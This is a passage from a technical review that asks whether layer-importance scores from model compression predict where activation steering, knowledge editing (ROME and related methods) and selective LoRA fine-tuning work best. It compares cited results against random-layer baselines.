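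The sign of the correlation is also hard to explain from theory. Steering should do less harm in layers with low sensitivity on general text, which would favour these layers if researchers weighed gain against harm, but Billa's correlation is with gain alone. Billa suggests that a vector has unpredictable effects where the residual stream is unstable. This is plausible, but the same correlation would appear if sensitivity and steering gain both followed a trend with depth.

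### Ranking layers by their effect on attention

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, reversed a compression idea for ranking layers. As a model generates text, each layer stores a key and a value vector for every token so that later tokens can attend to it. Some compression methods save memory by storing these vectors less precisely at layers where attention's output resembles its input. Kang and Kim instead looked for the layers where steering changes attention the most.

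The paper's steering method multiplies the keys of the tokens in the user's instruction by 100, rather than adding a vector to the residual stream. This makes the model attend more to the instruction. At each new token, the method first steers all layers. It accepts the steered model's most likely token only if that token's probability in the unsteered model is at least half that of the unsteered model's most likely token. Otherwise it weakens the steering by dropping the lower-ranked half of the layers, and tries again.

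To compute the ranking, Kang and Kim steer one layer at a time and measure the effect on attention throughout the network. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the order, the score is

s_l = sum over layers j of [d(in_j, out_j^(l)) + d(in_j^(l), out_j)]

where in_j and out_j are the input and output of attention at layer j, the superscript (l) marks the run in which layer l is steered, and d is one minus the cosine similarity. The first term reflects changes in what attention writes, and the second reflects changes in what it receives.

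One test of the ranking used Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval, which contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Accuracy was 77.5% without steering, 81.8% with the full method, 80.2% (± 0.7) with a random ranking, and 79.0% with the ranking reversed. The ranking helps, but a random one provides 2.7 of the 4.3 points gained. Even the reversed ranking beats no steering, probably because the check on each token prevents most of the harm.

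The choice of distance also matters. When Kang and Kim replaced cosine distance with straight-line distance (L2), accuracy on IFEval fell to 80.5%, about the same as with a random ranking, though the drop amounts to only about seven prompts. The difference was larger on a test with long documents, where the cosine ranking scored 62.0, L2 58.6 and the unsteered model 57.6. Kang and Kim's explanation is that attention weights always sum to one, so scaling the keys redistributes attention, which mainly changes the direction of the output.

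Kang and Kim's results are weak support for using Block Influence to choose where to steer. Both scores use cosine similarity, but Block Influence compares a layer's input and output in an ordinary run, while Kang and Kim have to steer each layer before they can score it. They also found that the most influential layers change with the task.

Kang and Kim's result is the opposite of Billa's. The most sensitive layers were the best to steer in one study and the worst in the other. The results are compatible because Kang and Kim measured the response to the steering they intended to use, while Billa measured the response to random noise. As the theory suggests, the average response over random directions can be a poor predictor of the response to a single chosen direction. Still, an engineer with a sensitivity ranking could cite one study for steering the most sensitive layers and the other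 for avoiding them.

### The missing test

The direct test of the shortcut for steering would correlate each layer's Block Influence, removal damage or quantization sensitivity with its steering effect. Neither Billa nor Kang and Kim ran this test, though both came close.

Someone who has already finished a sweep could do this with little extra work, because each compression score needs at most about one further run per layer. Billa's results show two things to report alongside the correlation: the correlation with depth held constant, and the gain from always steering at the same relative depth.

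### Scores built from examples of the behaviour

Most researchers who want to avoid a full sweep choose a layer using the examples they have already collected. They can score each layer from the residual stream activations used to build the steering vector, which takes almost no extra computation. Unlike a pruning ranking, these scores can differ between behaviours.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add together two such quantities, discriminability and consistency. Nguyen and colleagues describe discriminability as a ratio of this form:

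D = B / (B + W)

where B is the variation between the two groups of responses along the steering direction, and W is the variation within each group. If the two are equal, D is 0.5. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between each pair's own difference and the steering vector. A layer scores highly if the two groups are far apart and most pairs differ in the same direction. Sun and colleagues report better steering than with earlier ways of choosing layers. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, likewise use a measure of how well the two groups separate along the steering direction.

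Other methods use a threshold instead of a ranking. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers at every layer where the vector classifies its own examples with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, above 0.7. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) projects the average responses with and without the behaviour onto one shared direction and steers only at layers where the two projections have opposite signs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two groups overlapped in the early layers, had opposite signs in the middle layers, and were still separated, but less strongly, in the late layers.

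This rule depends on where zero happens to be. Projections of 1 and −1 are no further apart than projections of 5 and 3, but only the first pair passes. The rule may still suit Dang and Ngo's method, which rotates the stream within a plane instead of adding a vector. They compared the rule with steering a random half of the layers, the first half, the second half and all layers, and report that steering was much less effective without their rule. However, they chose the rotation angle that worked best with their rule and used it for all the alternatives, which gives their rule an advantage.

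Nguyen and colleagues' *TopoSteer* instead scores how much the difference between paired responses varies from one pair to another. It treats each pair's difference as a point, then joins all the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines, known as a minimum spanning tree. The score is the total length of this network, so a high score means that the differences vary a lot.

This preference is surprising because the steering vector is the average of the differences, and one would expect an average to work best when the pairs agree. It also conflicts with LayerNavigator. Nguyen and colleagues prove that increasing the variation between examples while holding the averages fixed lengthens the tree and lowers discriminability. Two methods with good reported results can therefore rank the same two layers in opposite orders. Neither geometry is an established explanation of where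 steering works, so agreement between a compression score and one of these scores would not show that the compression score predicts steering.

### How much better than a random layer?

A comparison with random layers shows how much these scores contribute. Nguyen and colleagues steered five models towards six personality traits and measured the average probability of the answer that fits the trait. The table gives their results for steering at a single layer.

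| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

In Llama-8B, steering at the layer TopoSteer chose gained 5.8 points over no steering, while steering at a random layer gained 2.4. Averaged over the five models, the gains were 2.7 points for TopoSteer, 2.4 for LayerNavigator and 1.3 for a random layer. About half of either selector's gain therefore came from steering itself rather than from the choice of layer. If an engineer steered Llama-8B at the layer with the lowest Block Influence and reached 80%, the result would be no better than picking a layer at random,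 even though it would look like a success.

In Qwen-7B, all the methods nearly tie, and none scores more than a point above the unsteered model. The layer may hardly matter in this model, or the steering may have been too weak to reveal a difference, since Nguyen and colleagues used a strength of 1.0 throughout. A layer sweep with the strength tuned at each layer could show which explanation is right.

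The version of TopoSteer in the last column first scales every difference to the same length, so only the directions affect the score. It did far better than the standard version in Qwen-3B and about the same in the other models. Over all combinations of model and number of steered layers (one to three), it beat LayerNavigator, the main competing method, in ten cases, lost in four and tied in one. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one, so TopoSteer looks clearly better than LayerNavigator only with this small change to the score.

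The score can also select a very different part of the network. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen-3B towards conscientiousness at three layers, LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23, and the probability of the answer that fits this trait was 51.6%. The equal-lengths version of TopoSteer selected layers 33 to 35, at the end of the network, and the probability was 84.9%. Each answer in this test is a single "Yes" or "No", so the test may favour late layers for the same reason that Billa's tests do. The result doesn't show that layers 33 to 35 would be good places to steer the model towards writing more conscientiously.

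Nguyen and colleagues also compared TopoSteer with a method that learns which layers to steer by testing them on labelled prompts. Averaged over steering one, two and three layers, testing gave 81.3% and TopoSteer 78.9%. For all six traits, testing took 15.9 minutes and TopoSteer took 8.4. TopoSteer would save more time when a judge has to read long responses, as in the sweeps by Hundia, Goyal and colleagues. But for behaviours that a yes-or-no question can measure, there is little reason to replace testing with a compression score.

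### Reading a concept and steering it

Steering at the layer where a classifier can best read the concept from the residual stream is common but often fails, and Billa's results show why. A linear classifier could identify the target answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. But in the sequence family, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the probability of the target word by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. In arithmetic, the same method worked well, raising the probability by 0.113, compared with 0.130 at the best layer.

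The residual stream in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, enough that a classifier can usually find some way to separate two groups. That doesn't mean the later layers use the same direction to choose a word. A small neural network could extract the next item in a sequence from layer 5 with 91% accuracy, while the logit lens scored zero until about layer 18, so the information was in the stream well before it took a form that the output matrix could use.

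The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer so that words become readable earlier, but it was a worse guide to steering than the uncorrected lens. When Billa used it to choose the layer, its choice was the best one for geography, but steering there gave only 88% of the best gain for word changes, 47% for sequences, 8% for analogies and −2% for arithmetic. Billa's explanation is that the uncorrected lens decodes the stream in the same way as the model's own output step, which also converts a steering vector into a change in word probabilities.

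Wang and colleagues found a similar gap for emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. Steering worked best in a fairly narrow band of layers in all three, but the best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, reading peaked at layer 27 and steering at layer 20. In MiniCPM-o, however, reading peaked earlier than steering, so always steering a few layers before the reading peak would not correct for the gap. The reading test was unusually demanding because the classifier was trained on sound or images and then tested on text. An ordinary text classifier might peak at a different layer.

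Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, but reached almost the opposite conclusion from Billa. They found that steering worked best in layers where the model's representation of the emotion was already stable but the next word was not yet determined. Billa found that steering had no effect until the layers where the answer was already readable through the lens. The difference probably comes from how each study measured success. Billa recorded the probability of a single next word, which a vector can change directly even near the end of the network. Wang and colleagues scored the emotion of passages up to 80 tokens long, which depends on many later word choices. The same model could therefore have two different best layers for what sounds like the same concept, and a compression score that matched one of them would not match the other.

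### Does the best layer depend on the input?

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the effective layers depend strongly on the concept, and that testing at one fixed layer can make steering seem unreliable when it would have a strong effect at another. This makes a compression ranking less useful than it would be if one layer worked for every behaviour and every prompt. The paper's score, which measures how the examples align before any steering, tends to be high at layers where steering works well.

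In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) looked for differences between individual inputs. They used multiple-choice questions about 13 behaviours and steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at every layer with seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the slope of the target answer's log-odds against steering strength. Llama's average slope at a fixed layer was 1.26, so raising the strength by 1 multiplied the odds of the target answer by about 3.5.

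On average, the best layer for a single question was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen, which has 40. Using the best layer for each question would have increased the slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures are upper limits, because Gadgil and colleagues picked each layer after seeing how well it worked, so the result could not be worse than at a fixed layer.

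They then trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the question. On new questions, its choices raised the average slope from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen (12%). The variation between inputs is therefore partly predictable, but the network missed much of the possible gain. The method also still requires a search, because its training data came from a full sweep of the layers for every training question.

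Steering weakened when Gadgil and colleagues added text to the user's message that worked against the target behaviour. The slope fell by 18% in Llama and 37% in Qwen at the fixed layer, and by 22% and 31% with the predicted layers. Because the loss was similar when the layer could vary, a bad choice of layer probably explains only part of it. The vector itself may also fit the new prompts less well. Layer choice did matter in some cases. For openness in Qwen, steering at the fixed layer pushed the model away from the target behaviour on average, while the predicted layers restored the intended effect. Adversarial changes to the text can also move the best layer, by as many as 17 positions in experiments on two model families.

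This variation limits what any fixed ranking can achieve, but a fixed layer can still be useful. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil and colleagues chose a fixed layer for each behaviour with a separate sweep. Steering at those layers pushed the model in the intended direction on 75% of questions in Llama and 83% in Qwen. A compression score that recommends one layer for the whole model could at best come close to those results.

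## Layer-by-layer knowledge-editing experiments

In knowledge editing, researchers can check directly whether the target fact changed and whether related facts stayed the same. Editing experiments have also tested the broader assumption that finding the layers a model relies on for something tells you where to change it. Most of these experiments test related scores, based on gradients or on how much a layer's state contributes to the answer, rather than Block Influence or quantization sensitivity.

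### A rank-one edit, step by step

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which most of these experiments use in some form. ROME treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward network, W, as a memory. When the model processes a subject such as "Space Needle", the layer's neurons produce a pattern of activity k, called the key. Multiplying W by the key gives a vector Wk, called the value, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

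To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME takes three steps at a chosen layer:

1. It runs the model on the subject after 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activity at the subject's last token. This gives the key k*.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value v* that would make "Paris" the likely answer if the layer wrote it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
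3. It changes W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)′ / (k*′C⁻¹k*)

The matrix C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by v* − Wk* multiplied by k*′C⁻¹k / k*′C⁻¹k*. If this ratio is 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower's key, the output for that key changes by a twentieth as much as the output for k*.

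In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, editing made the new answer more likely than the old one for all edited prompts and 96% of rephrased ones. The model still preferred the true answer for 75% of similar subjects, compared with 78% before editing. The formula can be applied at any layer, so the user has to choose which one to edit.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt:

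- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and usually gives the right answer.
- In the corrupted run, random noise added to the subject's initial vectors usually makes the model lose the answer.
- In the restored run, the noise remains, but one hidden state from the clean run replaces its corrupted counterpart.

A state's tracing effect is how much restoring it in the corrupted run raises the probability of the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

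Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at every layer. Edits at layer 18 carried over best to rephrased questions. That layer is within the middle range that tracing had highlighted, which they took as support for choosing layers by tracing. But tracing effects and editing success could both peak near the middle of a network for unrelated reasons. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing could find the right range, but no single layer within it would be best.

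### Does the location of a fact predict where to edit it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link fact by fact. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where that particular fact has a strong tracing effect. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew, and used ROME to replace each one at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success by

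rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A rise from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875. They also put the tracing effect on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the right answer, and they restored five neighbouring layers at a time.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained:

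| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit will work. ROME achieved an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6, even though many facts had their strongest tracing effects at layers 1–3 or 16–20.

The 94.7% probably reflects one bad layer, so it is not strong evidence that the exact layer matters. The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the difference between layers must come from the last one. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict. But the same conclusion held for GPT-2 XL and for scores on rephrased questions and similar subjects, where high scores are harder to reach. It also held when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting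 hidden states to zero, the study's closest test to removal damage.

They also tried tasks that should suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect and the layer together explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance than the layer alone. The relationship was strongest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

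Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored in other layers. For example, a large enough contribution towards "Paris" at layer 6 could outweigh contributions towards "Seattle" from earlier or later layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left this as a hypothesis. One difficulty they noted is that swapping a model's layers badly damages the model, so the point at which information enters the residual stream should matter.

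Their main test compares facts with one another, while a compression score ranks the layers the same way for every fact. A score could fail to predict which facts can be edited well at layer 6 and still identify the best layer on average. The 1.6% figure is more relevant because it also includes differences between layers. It suggests that tracing effects did not clearly separate even the last layer, where editing fails, from the rest.

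Other studies have found tracing more useful. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects gave better and more specific edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* compared layers chosen by tracing with always editing the last three layers in its Gemma3 experiment with images and text. The layers chosen by tracing did only 0.4 points better on the edited questions, but 4.1 points better on a fine-grained test of generalization. These results suggest that tracing can beat a poor default, but they don't show that it finds the best layer for each fact.

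### One layer for most facts

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* instead tests every layer on every fact. The study uses R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, on three models and five datasets. For each dataset, it compares the single layer that works best across all facts, the "golden layer", with the best layer for each fact. It measures rewrite accuracy, the share of tokens in the new answer that the edited model predicts correctly.

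The table gives the golden layer for each dataset, numbered from 0, with its rewrite accuracy.

| Model | ZSRE | WikiBio | WikiCounterfact | WikiRecent | Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 19 (100%) | 19 (83%) | 15 (95%) | 17 (99%) | 18 (99%) |
| LLaMA2-7B (32 layers) | 10 (97%) | 13 (99%) | 12 (99%) | 19 (98%) | 4 (100%) |
| Gemma3-12B (48 layers) | 18 (98%) | 13 (85%) | 13 (94%) | 19 (98%) | 35 (100%) |

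In five of the 15 cases, the golden layer was statistically indistinguishable from choosing the best layer for each fact. Most of the other gaps were small. The notable exceptions were on WikiBio, where the new answers are long biographical statements. GPT-2 XL scored 83% there with one layer and 89% with the best layer for each fact, and Gemma3 scored 85% and 93%. Even these gaps probably overstate how much worse a fixed layer performs, because the study picked each fact's best layer after seeing the results.

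The paper concludes that golden layers depend on the model and are largely independent of the data. The layer numbers support this well only for GPT-2 XL, where they all fall between 15 and 19. In LLaMA2 they range from 4 to 19, and in Gemma3 from 13 to 35. Performance varies less than the layer number because many layers perform nearly equally well. Choosing the layer on a different dataset lowered rewrite accuracy by only 1.8 points on average. The drop was larger for Gemma3 on WikiBio, from 85% with a layer chosen on WikiBio to 71% with the layer chosen on ZSRE.

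An engineer can find a good layer to edit by testing layers on a small sample of facts. In GPT-2 XL, a test on about 100 facts from ZSRE selected layer 15, which scored 99.6% on the remaining facts, compared with 99.9% for layer 19.

The golden layer depends on the measure and the editing method as well as the model. In GPT-2 XL, editing the last layer best preserved unrelated facts on all five datasets, perhaps because edits there have little effect on anything. *Backward Lens* (2024) identifies layers 30–40 of the same model as the best candidates for a gradient-based editor, much later than the golden layers for R-ROME.

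*HiEdit* (2026) gives some evidence for choosing layers separately for each fact. In Llama-3-8B, its trained selector did better than random layer selection. It selected layers 20 and 24 more often for facts about music, and layers 14 and 15 more often for facts about diseases, but these topic differences come from only 32 facts. The improvement over random selection is compatible with the golden-layer result, because a good fixed layer would also do better than random layers.

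### Gradient size and gradient agreement

If a good fixed layer exists, a score might find it without any trial edits. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* compares three ways of choosing the layer: causal tracing, SaLEM, and the paper's own method, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). SaLEM uses the gradient of the loss on the new fact, so it resembles the gradient-times-weight scores used in pruning. The table shows results for R-ROME on GPT-2 XL and ZSRE. The random row averages the results from three randomly chosen layers.

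| Layer chosen by | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaLEM | 69.1% | 59.5% | 64.1% |
| Random choice | 85.4% | 59.2% | 97.0% |
| Causal tracing | 96.7% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| LGA | 98.5% | 81.5% | 95.4% |

SaLEM's layer did much worse than random choice on edited questions, and editing there also changed many unrelated facts. LGA came close to the best layer on edited questions, but on rephrased questions it was seven points short of the best layer, which scored 88.4%.

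LGA calculates two gradients for each fact in a sample, both with respect to the weights of one layer's feed-forward network. The gradient g comes from the loss on the old answer, and g′ from the loss on the new one. The layer's score is their inner product, summed over the sample:

φ = Σ g·g′ = Σ |g| |g′| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. After discarding layers with outlying scores, the method picks the highest. This was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

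Suppose both gradients have length 10 at layer A but are perpendicular, while at layer B both have length 3 and point the same way. Ranking by gradient size would select layer A. LGA selects layer B, because the inner product is 0 at layer A and 9 at layer B.

It is odd that this rule works for replacing facts, because a positive inner product means that a small gradient step towards the new answer also makes the old answer more likely. The rule may work because the two gradients share whatever the answers have in common. "Seattle" and "Paris" are both cities given in reply to the same question, so their gradients may agree most at layers that process the subject and the kind of answer required.

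The paper's mathematical justification does not explain why the inner product works better than gradient size. The paper proves that the smallest weight change that lowers the new answer's loss by δ has length δ/|g′|, and that a large inner product guarantees this length is small. But the length depends only on |g′|, so if the aim were the smallest weight change, the layer with the largest |g′| would be the best choice. Gradient size fails in GPT-2 XL, which suggests that good editing layers are not simply those that need the smallest change.

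A further test on WikiBio removed the old answer's gradient from LGA and ranked layers by |g′| alone. In GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy fell from 75% to 41%, the same as SaLEM's. In LLaMA2 and Gemma3, the results did not change. The evidence that pairing the gradients helps therefore comes only from GPT-2 XL, which was released in 2019.

SaLEM's loss to random choice also rests on a narrow comparison of one selected layer with three random ones on one dataset. On WikiRecent, SaLEM's layer in GPT-2 XL scored 98.3%, slightly ahead of LGA's 97.4%. In LLaMA2 on ZSRE, random layers averaged 95.8% and LGA's layer scored 96.3%, so there was little for any selector to gain. The ranking can also change after several edits. After ten edits in a row on ZSRE, LGA's layer led in GPT-2 XL with 83%, compared with 51% for tracing and 18% for SaLEM. In Gemma3 it came last with 49%, compared with 65% for tracing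 and 61% for SaLEM. Each of these ten-edit figures rests on only ten facts.

Neuron activity may also help identify which layer to edit. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edits the layer whose feed-forward neurons respond most strongly to the fact, along with its two neighbours. Like the gradient scores, this measure is computed from the specific fact being edited. A pruning score computed on general text contains less information about that fact, so it is unlikely to identify a better layer.

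In GPT-2 XL, the best layer to edit varies little across datasets, but an importance score can still fail to identify it. The golden layers for all five datasets lie within a span of five layers, yet on four of the datasets the layer SaLEM selected scored between 19 and 42 points below the best.

### Pruning and repairing the same model

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) compared removal and editing more directly, using one small model and one metric. An AI agent edited weights, pruned neurons and removed layers in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0. The metric was BLEU, which measures how closely the text of the model's answer to a differential equation matches a reference answer. On one type of equation, the edits raised BLEU from 0.46 to between 0.55 and 0.59 by changing the notation, without making more of the solutions correct. The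 experiment is therefore closer to changing a model's style than to editing a fact.

Koltcov and colleagues ranked the model's 250,880 feed-forward neurons with a version of the Wanda score, which multiplies a neuron's average activity by the length of its output weights. They then checked where the edited neurons fell in that ranking. The three editing runs gave different answers:

- One run edited 64 neurons in layers 15 and 19. Their median importance was at the 98th percentile within their layer, and none of the three pruning runs removed any of them.
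- Another edited 85 neurons in the last layer, with a median at the 55th percentile. One pruning run removed 31 of these.
- The remaining run changed no neurons at all, only two rows of the matrix that converts tokens to vectors.

The neurons that matter for removal therefore matched the ones to edit in only one of the three runs. Even that match is partly a result of how the agent chose the 64 neurons. It picked them for their large gradients, and the gradient of a neuron's output weights grows with the neuron's activity, which also raises its Wanda score.

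For whole layers, editing succeeded where the importance score was low. Block Influence scores ranked layers 15 and 17 as the two most expendable, but layer 15 was one of the two that the agent edited successfully in the first run. The layers weren't expendable either, since removing both cut the share of correct solutions from 80% to 6%. Avoiding layers with low Block Influence would have meant missing a workable place to edit, though a single layer can't establish a general rule.

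The pruning runs also differed in which layers lost the most neurons. One removed 15% of the neurons, mostly from the last layers, and another removed 12.5%, mostly from the first six. Both pruned models still solved about 85% of the equations, compared with 88% before pruning. The two runs had only 86 removed neurons in common, while random selections of the same sizes would share about 4,700. This model therefore had no single set of unimportant neurons that a compression score could identify.

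In *Tree-Ising*, Salloum and Ali (2026) compared a layer-removal score with the layers where an edit had worked. Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck repeating itself when it reasons, and an AI agent had largely fixed this by editing the feed-forward networks in layers 15 and 19. Salloum and Ali used gradients to estimate how removing each layer's feed-forward output would affect the probability of continuing a loop. The four highest-scoring layers were 14, 21, 18 and 16, which include neither edited layer. They computed the score on examples of the looping, so the miss cannot be due to using general text.

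A different score did identify layers 15 and 19. It measured how much more each feed-forward network pushes the residual stream in a "loop" direction when the model is repeating itself than when it is making progress. These two layers ranked highest once Salloum and Ali excluded the last layer, a rule they set after seeing the scores. The same rule selected layers 15 and 19 again in Qwen3.5-2B, and editing them raised accuracy on GSM8K from 21.6% to 69.4%. The two models share an architecture, so the second result is not fully independent. Editing the removal score's top layers might also have worked. In the larger model, a stronger edit that also included layer 14 reached 71.8%.

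## Fine-tuning experiments that choose layers by score

Researchers who train only some of a model's layers with LoRA often choose them with a score taken directly from pruning. These experiments come closest to testing whether importance scores can predict where an intervention will work. The usual rule is to train the layers that pruning would keep, because a layer that changes the residual stream a lot seems to contribute more to the model's output.

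If choosing layers by score works, training the selected layers should do about as well as training all of them, and better than training the same number of layers chosen without a score. The second comparison matters more here because training fewer layers can help regardless of which layers they are, for example by preserving more of the model's existing knowledge.

### Half the layers, chosen by CKA

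In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) scored each layer by one minus the CKA between its input and output, computed on examples of the new task. They added LoRA matrices only to the highest-scoring half of the layers. They trained three models on mathematics and on programming, and used two tests for each subject. The table shows the average of the four test scores.

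| Model | All layers | Half, by CKA | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 25.6% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 50.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.2% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

In LLaMA 2 and Mistral, fine-tuning the half of the layers chosen by score worked better than fine-tuning all of them. But fine-tuning the middle half also beat fine-tuning all layers in both models, and in LLaMA 2 it achieved most of the same gain. The all-layer figures come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so part of the difference may come from the training set-up. The comparison with the middle half is less affected by this, because Ogawa and colleagues ran both experiments themselves.

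They repeated that comparison with PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the largest singular directions of each weight matrix. Across both methods, three models and four tests, the CKA choice beat the middle half in 13 of 24 comparisons. Its average lead was 0.5 points, and two thirds of that came from Mistral's result on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where it scored 48.2% with the CKA choice and 40.6% with the middle half. Ogawa and colleagues argue that the score is valuable because it avoids such failures, as the CKA choice never lost by more than 2.7 points. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one failure, on a small test where the middle-half result varied by about three points between runs.

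The study by Ogawa and colleagues has no random baseline, though its rule of training every second layer comes close to one. They trained six layers of RoBERTa, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, for each of the eight language-understanding tasks in the GLUE benchmark. On average, the layers chosen by CKA beat every second layer by only 0.4 points, the middle six by 0.2, the last six by 1.3 and the first six by 2.5. Some choices were therefore worse than others, but evenly spaced layers chosen without any score did nearly as well as those chosen by CKA.

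Ogawa and colleagues excluded the first layer, but including it changed the average by less than 0.2 points, which is another sign that the exact set of layers matters little. They excluded it because it gets almost the highest possible CKA score in these models. The classification token has the same initial vector in every input, so nothing is left of it after CKA subtracts the average across inputs.

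They also compared CKA with an earlier method that selects layers by Fisher information. In DeBERTa, a similar model, fine-tuning the layers chosen by Fisher information gave an average score of 80.8, compared with 88.2 for the layers chosen by CKA and 88.5 for all layers. Half of the gap between the two methods came from one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the Fisher choice scored 58%, little better than guessing, and the CKA choice scored 88%. In RoBERTa, the two methods' averages differed by only about half a point.

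### Low cosine similarity against random layers

*Where to Adapt Matters* scores layers almost as Block Influence does, but uses only the last token of each of 100 prompts from the new task. It then trains the layers whose input and output have a cosine similarity below 0.85. The ranking changes little with the number of prompts, since a single prompt gives a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from 1,000 prompts, and 100 prompts give 0.999.

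The main experiment fine-tuned four models on mathematics, then tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. It also tested them on three sets of commonsense and science questions to measure how much general ability they had kept. The control trained the same number of layers, chosen at random. The numbers are average accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Maths: all layers | Maths: random | Maths: low similarity | General: before training | General: all layers | General: random | General: low similarity |
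|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.8 | 51.4 | 52.2 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.0 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.4 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

The selected layers beat the random ones in all four models on both measures, by 0.5 to 1.6 points in mathematics and 1.4 to 7.7 points in general ability. This is the best evidence that a pruning score can help decide where to fine-tune. But the mathematics gains are small, and one of the three tests, AQuA, has only 254 questions, which alone gives the average a sampling error of about one point. Layers chosen by an uninformative score would also beat random ones in all four models one time in 16 by chance.

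The gains in general ability are larger but harder to interpret. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B scored 32% on the general questions, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 59%. After fine-tuning on programming, which should teach nothing about everyday situations, Llama-3-8B scored between 62% and 67%. It evidently knew many of the answers before fine-tuning but did not give them in the expected form. The test thus measures answer format as well as knowledge, and training the selected layers may have produced higher scores partly because it disturbed the format less.

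On programming, fine-tuning only the selected layers also scored higher than fine-tuning all layers, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. But the comparison with random layers covers only mathematics.

The paper's explanation is that low similarity indicates high Fisher information, meaning that small changes to the layer's weights have a large effect on the task. The rank correlation between similarity and Fisher score ranged from −0.76 to −0.91 across the four models and two tasks. The p-values for the two smaller Llama models seem to have been calculated for 32 layers, but the models have 16 and 28. With the correct number, the p-value for Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics is about 0.0001 instead of 0.00000001, so the relationship is still statistically significant.

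It is less clear what the relationship means. Fisher scores were high in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again at the end, and similarity roughly mirrored this curve. A rule based only on a layer's position might therefore select much the same layers. The paper also proves a lower bound:

Fisher score of layer l ≥ A_l × (1 − similarity of layer l)

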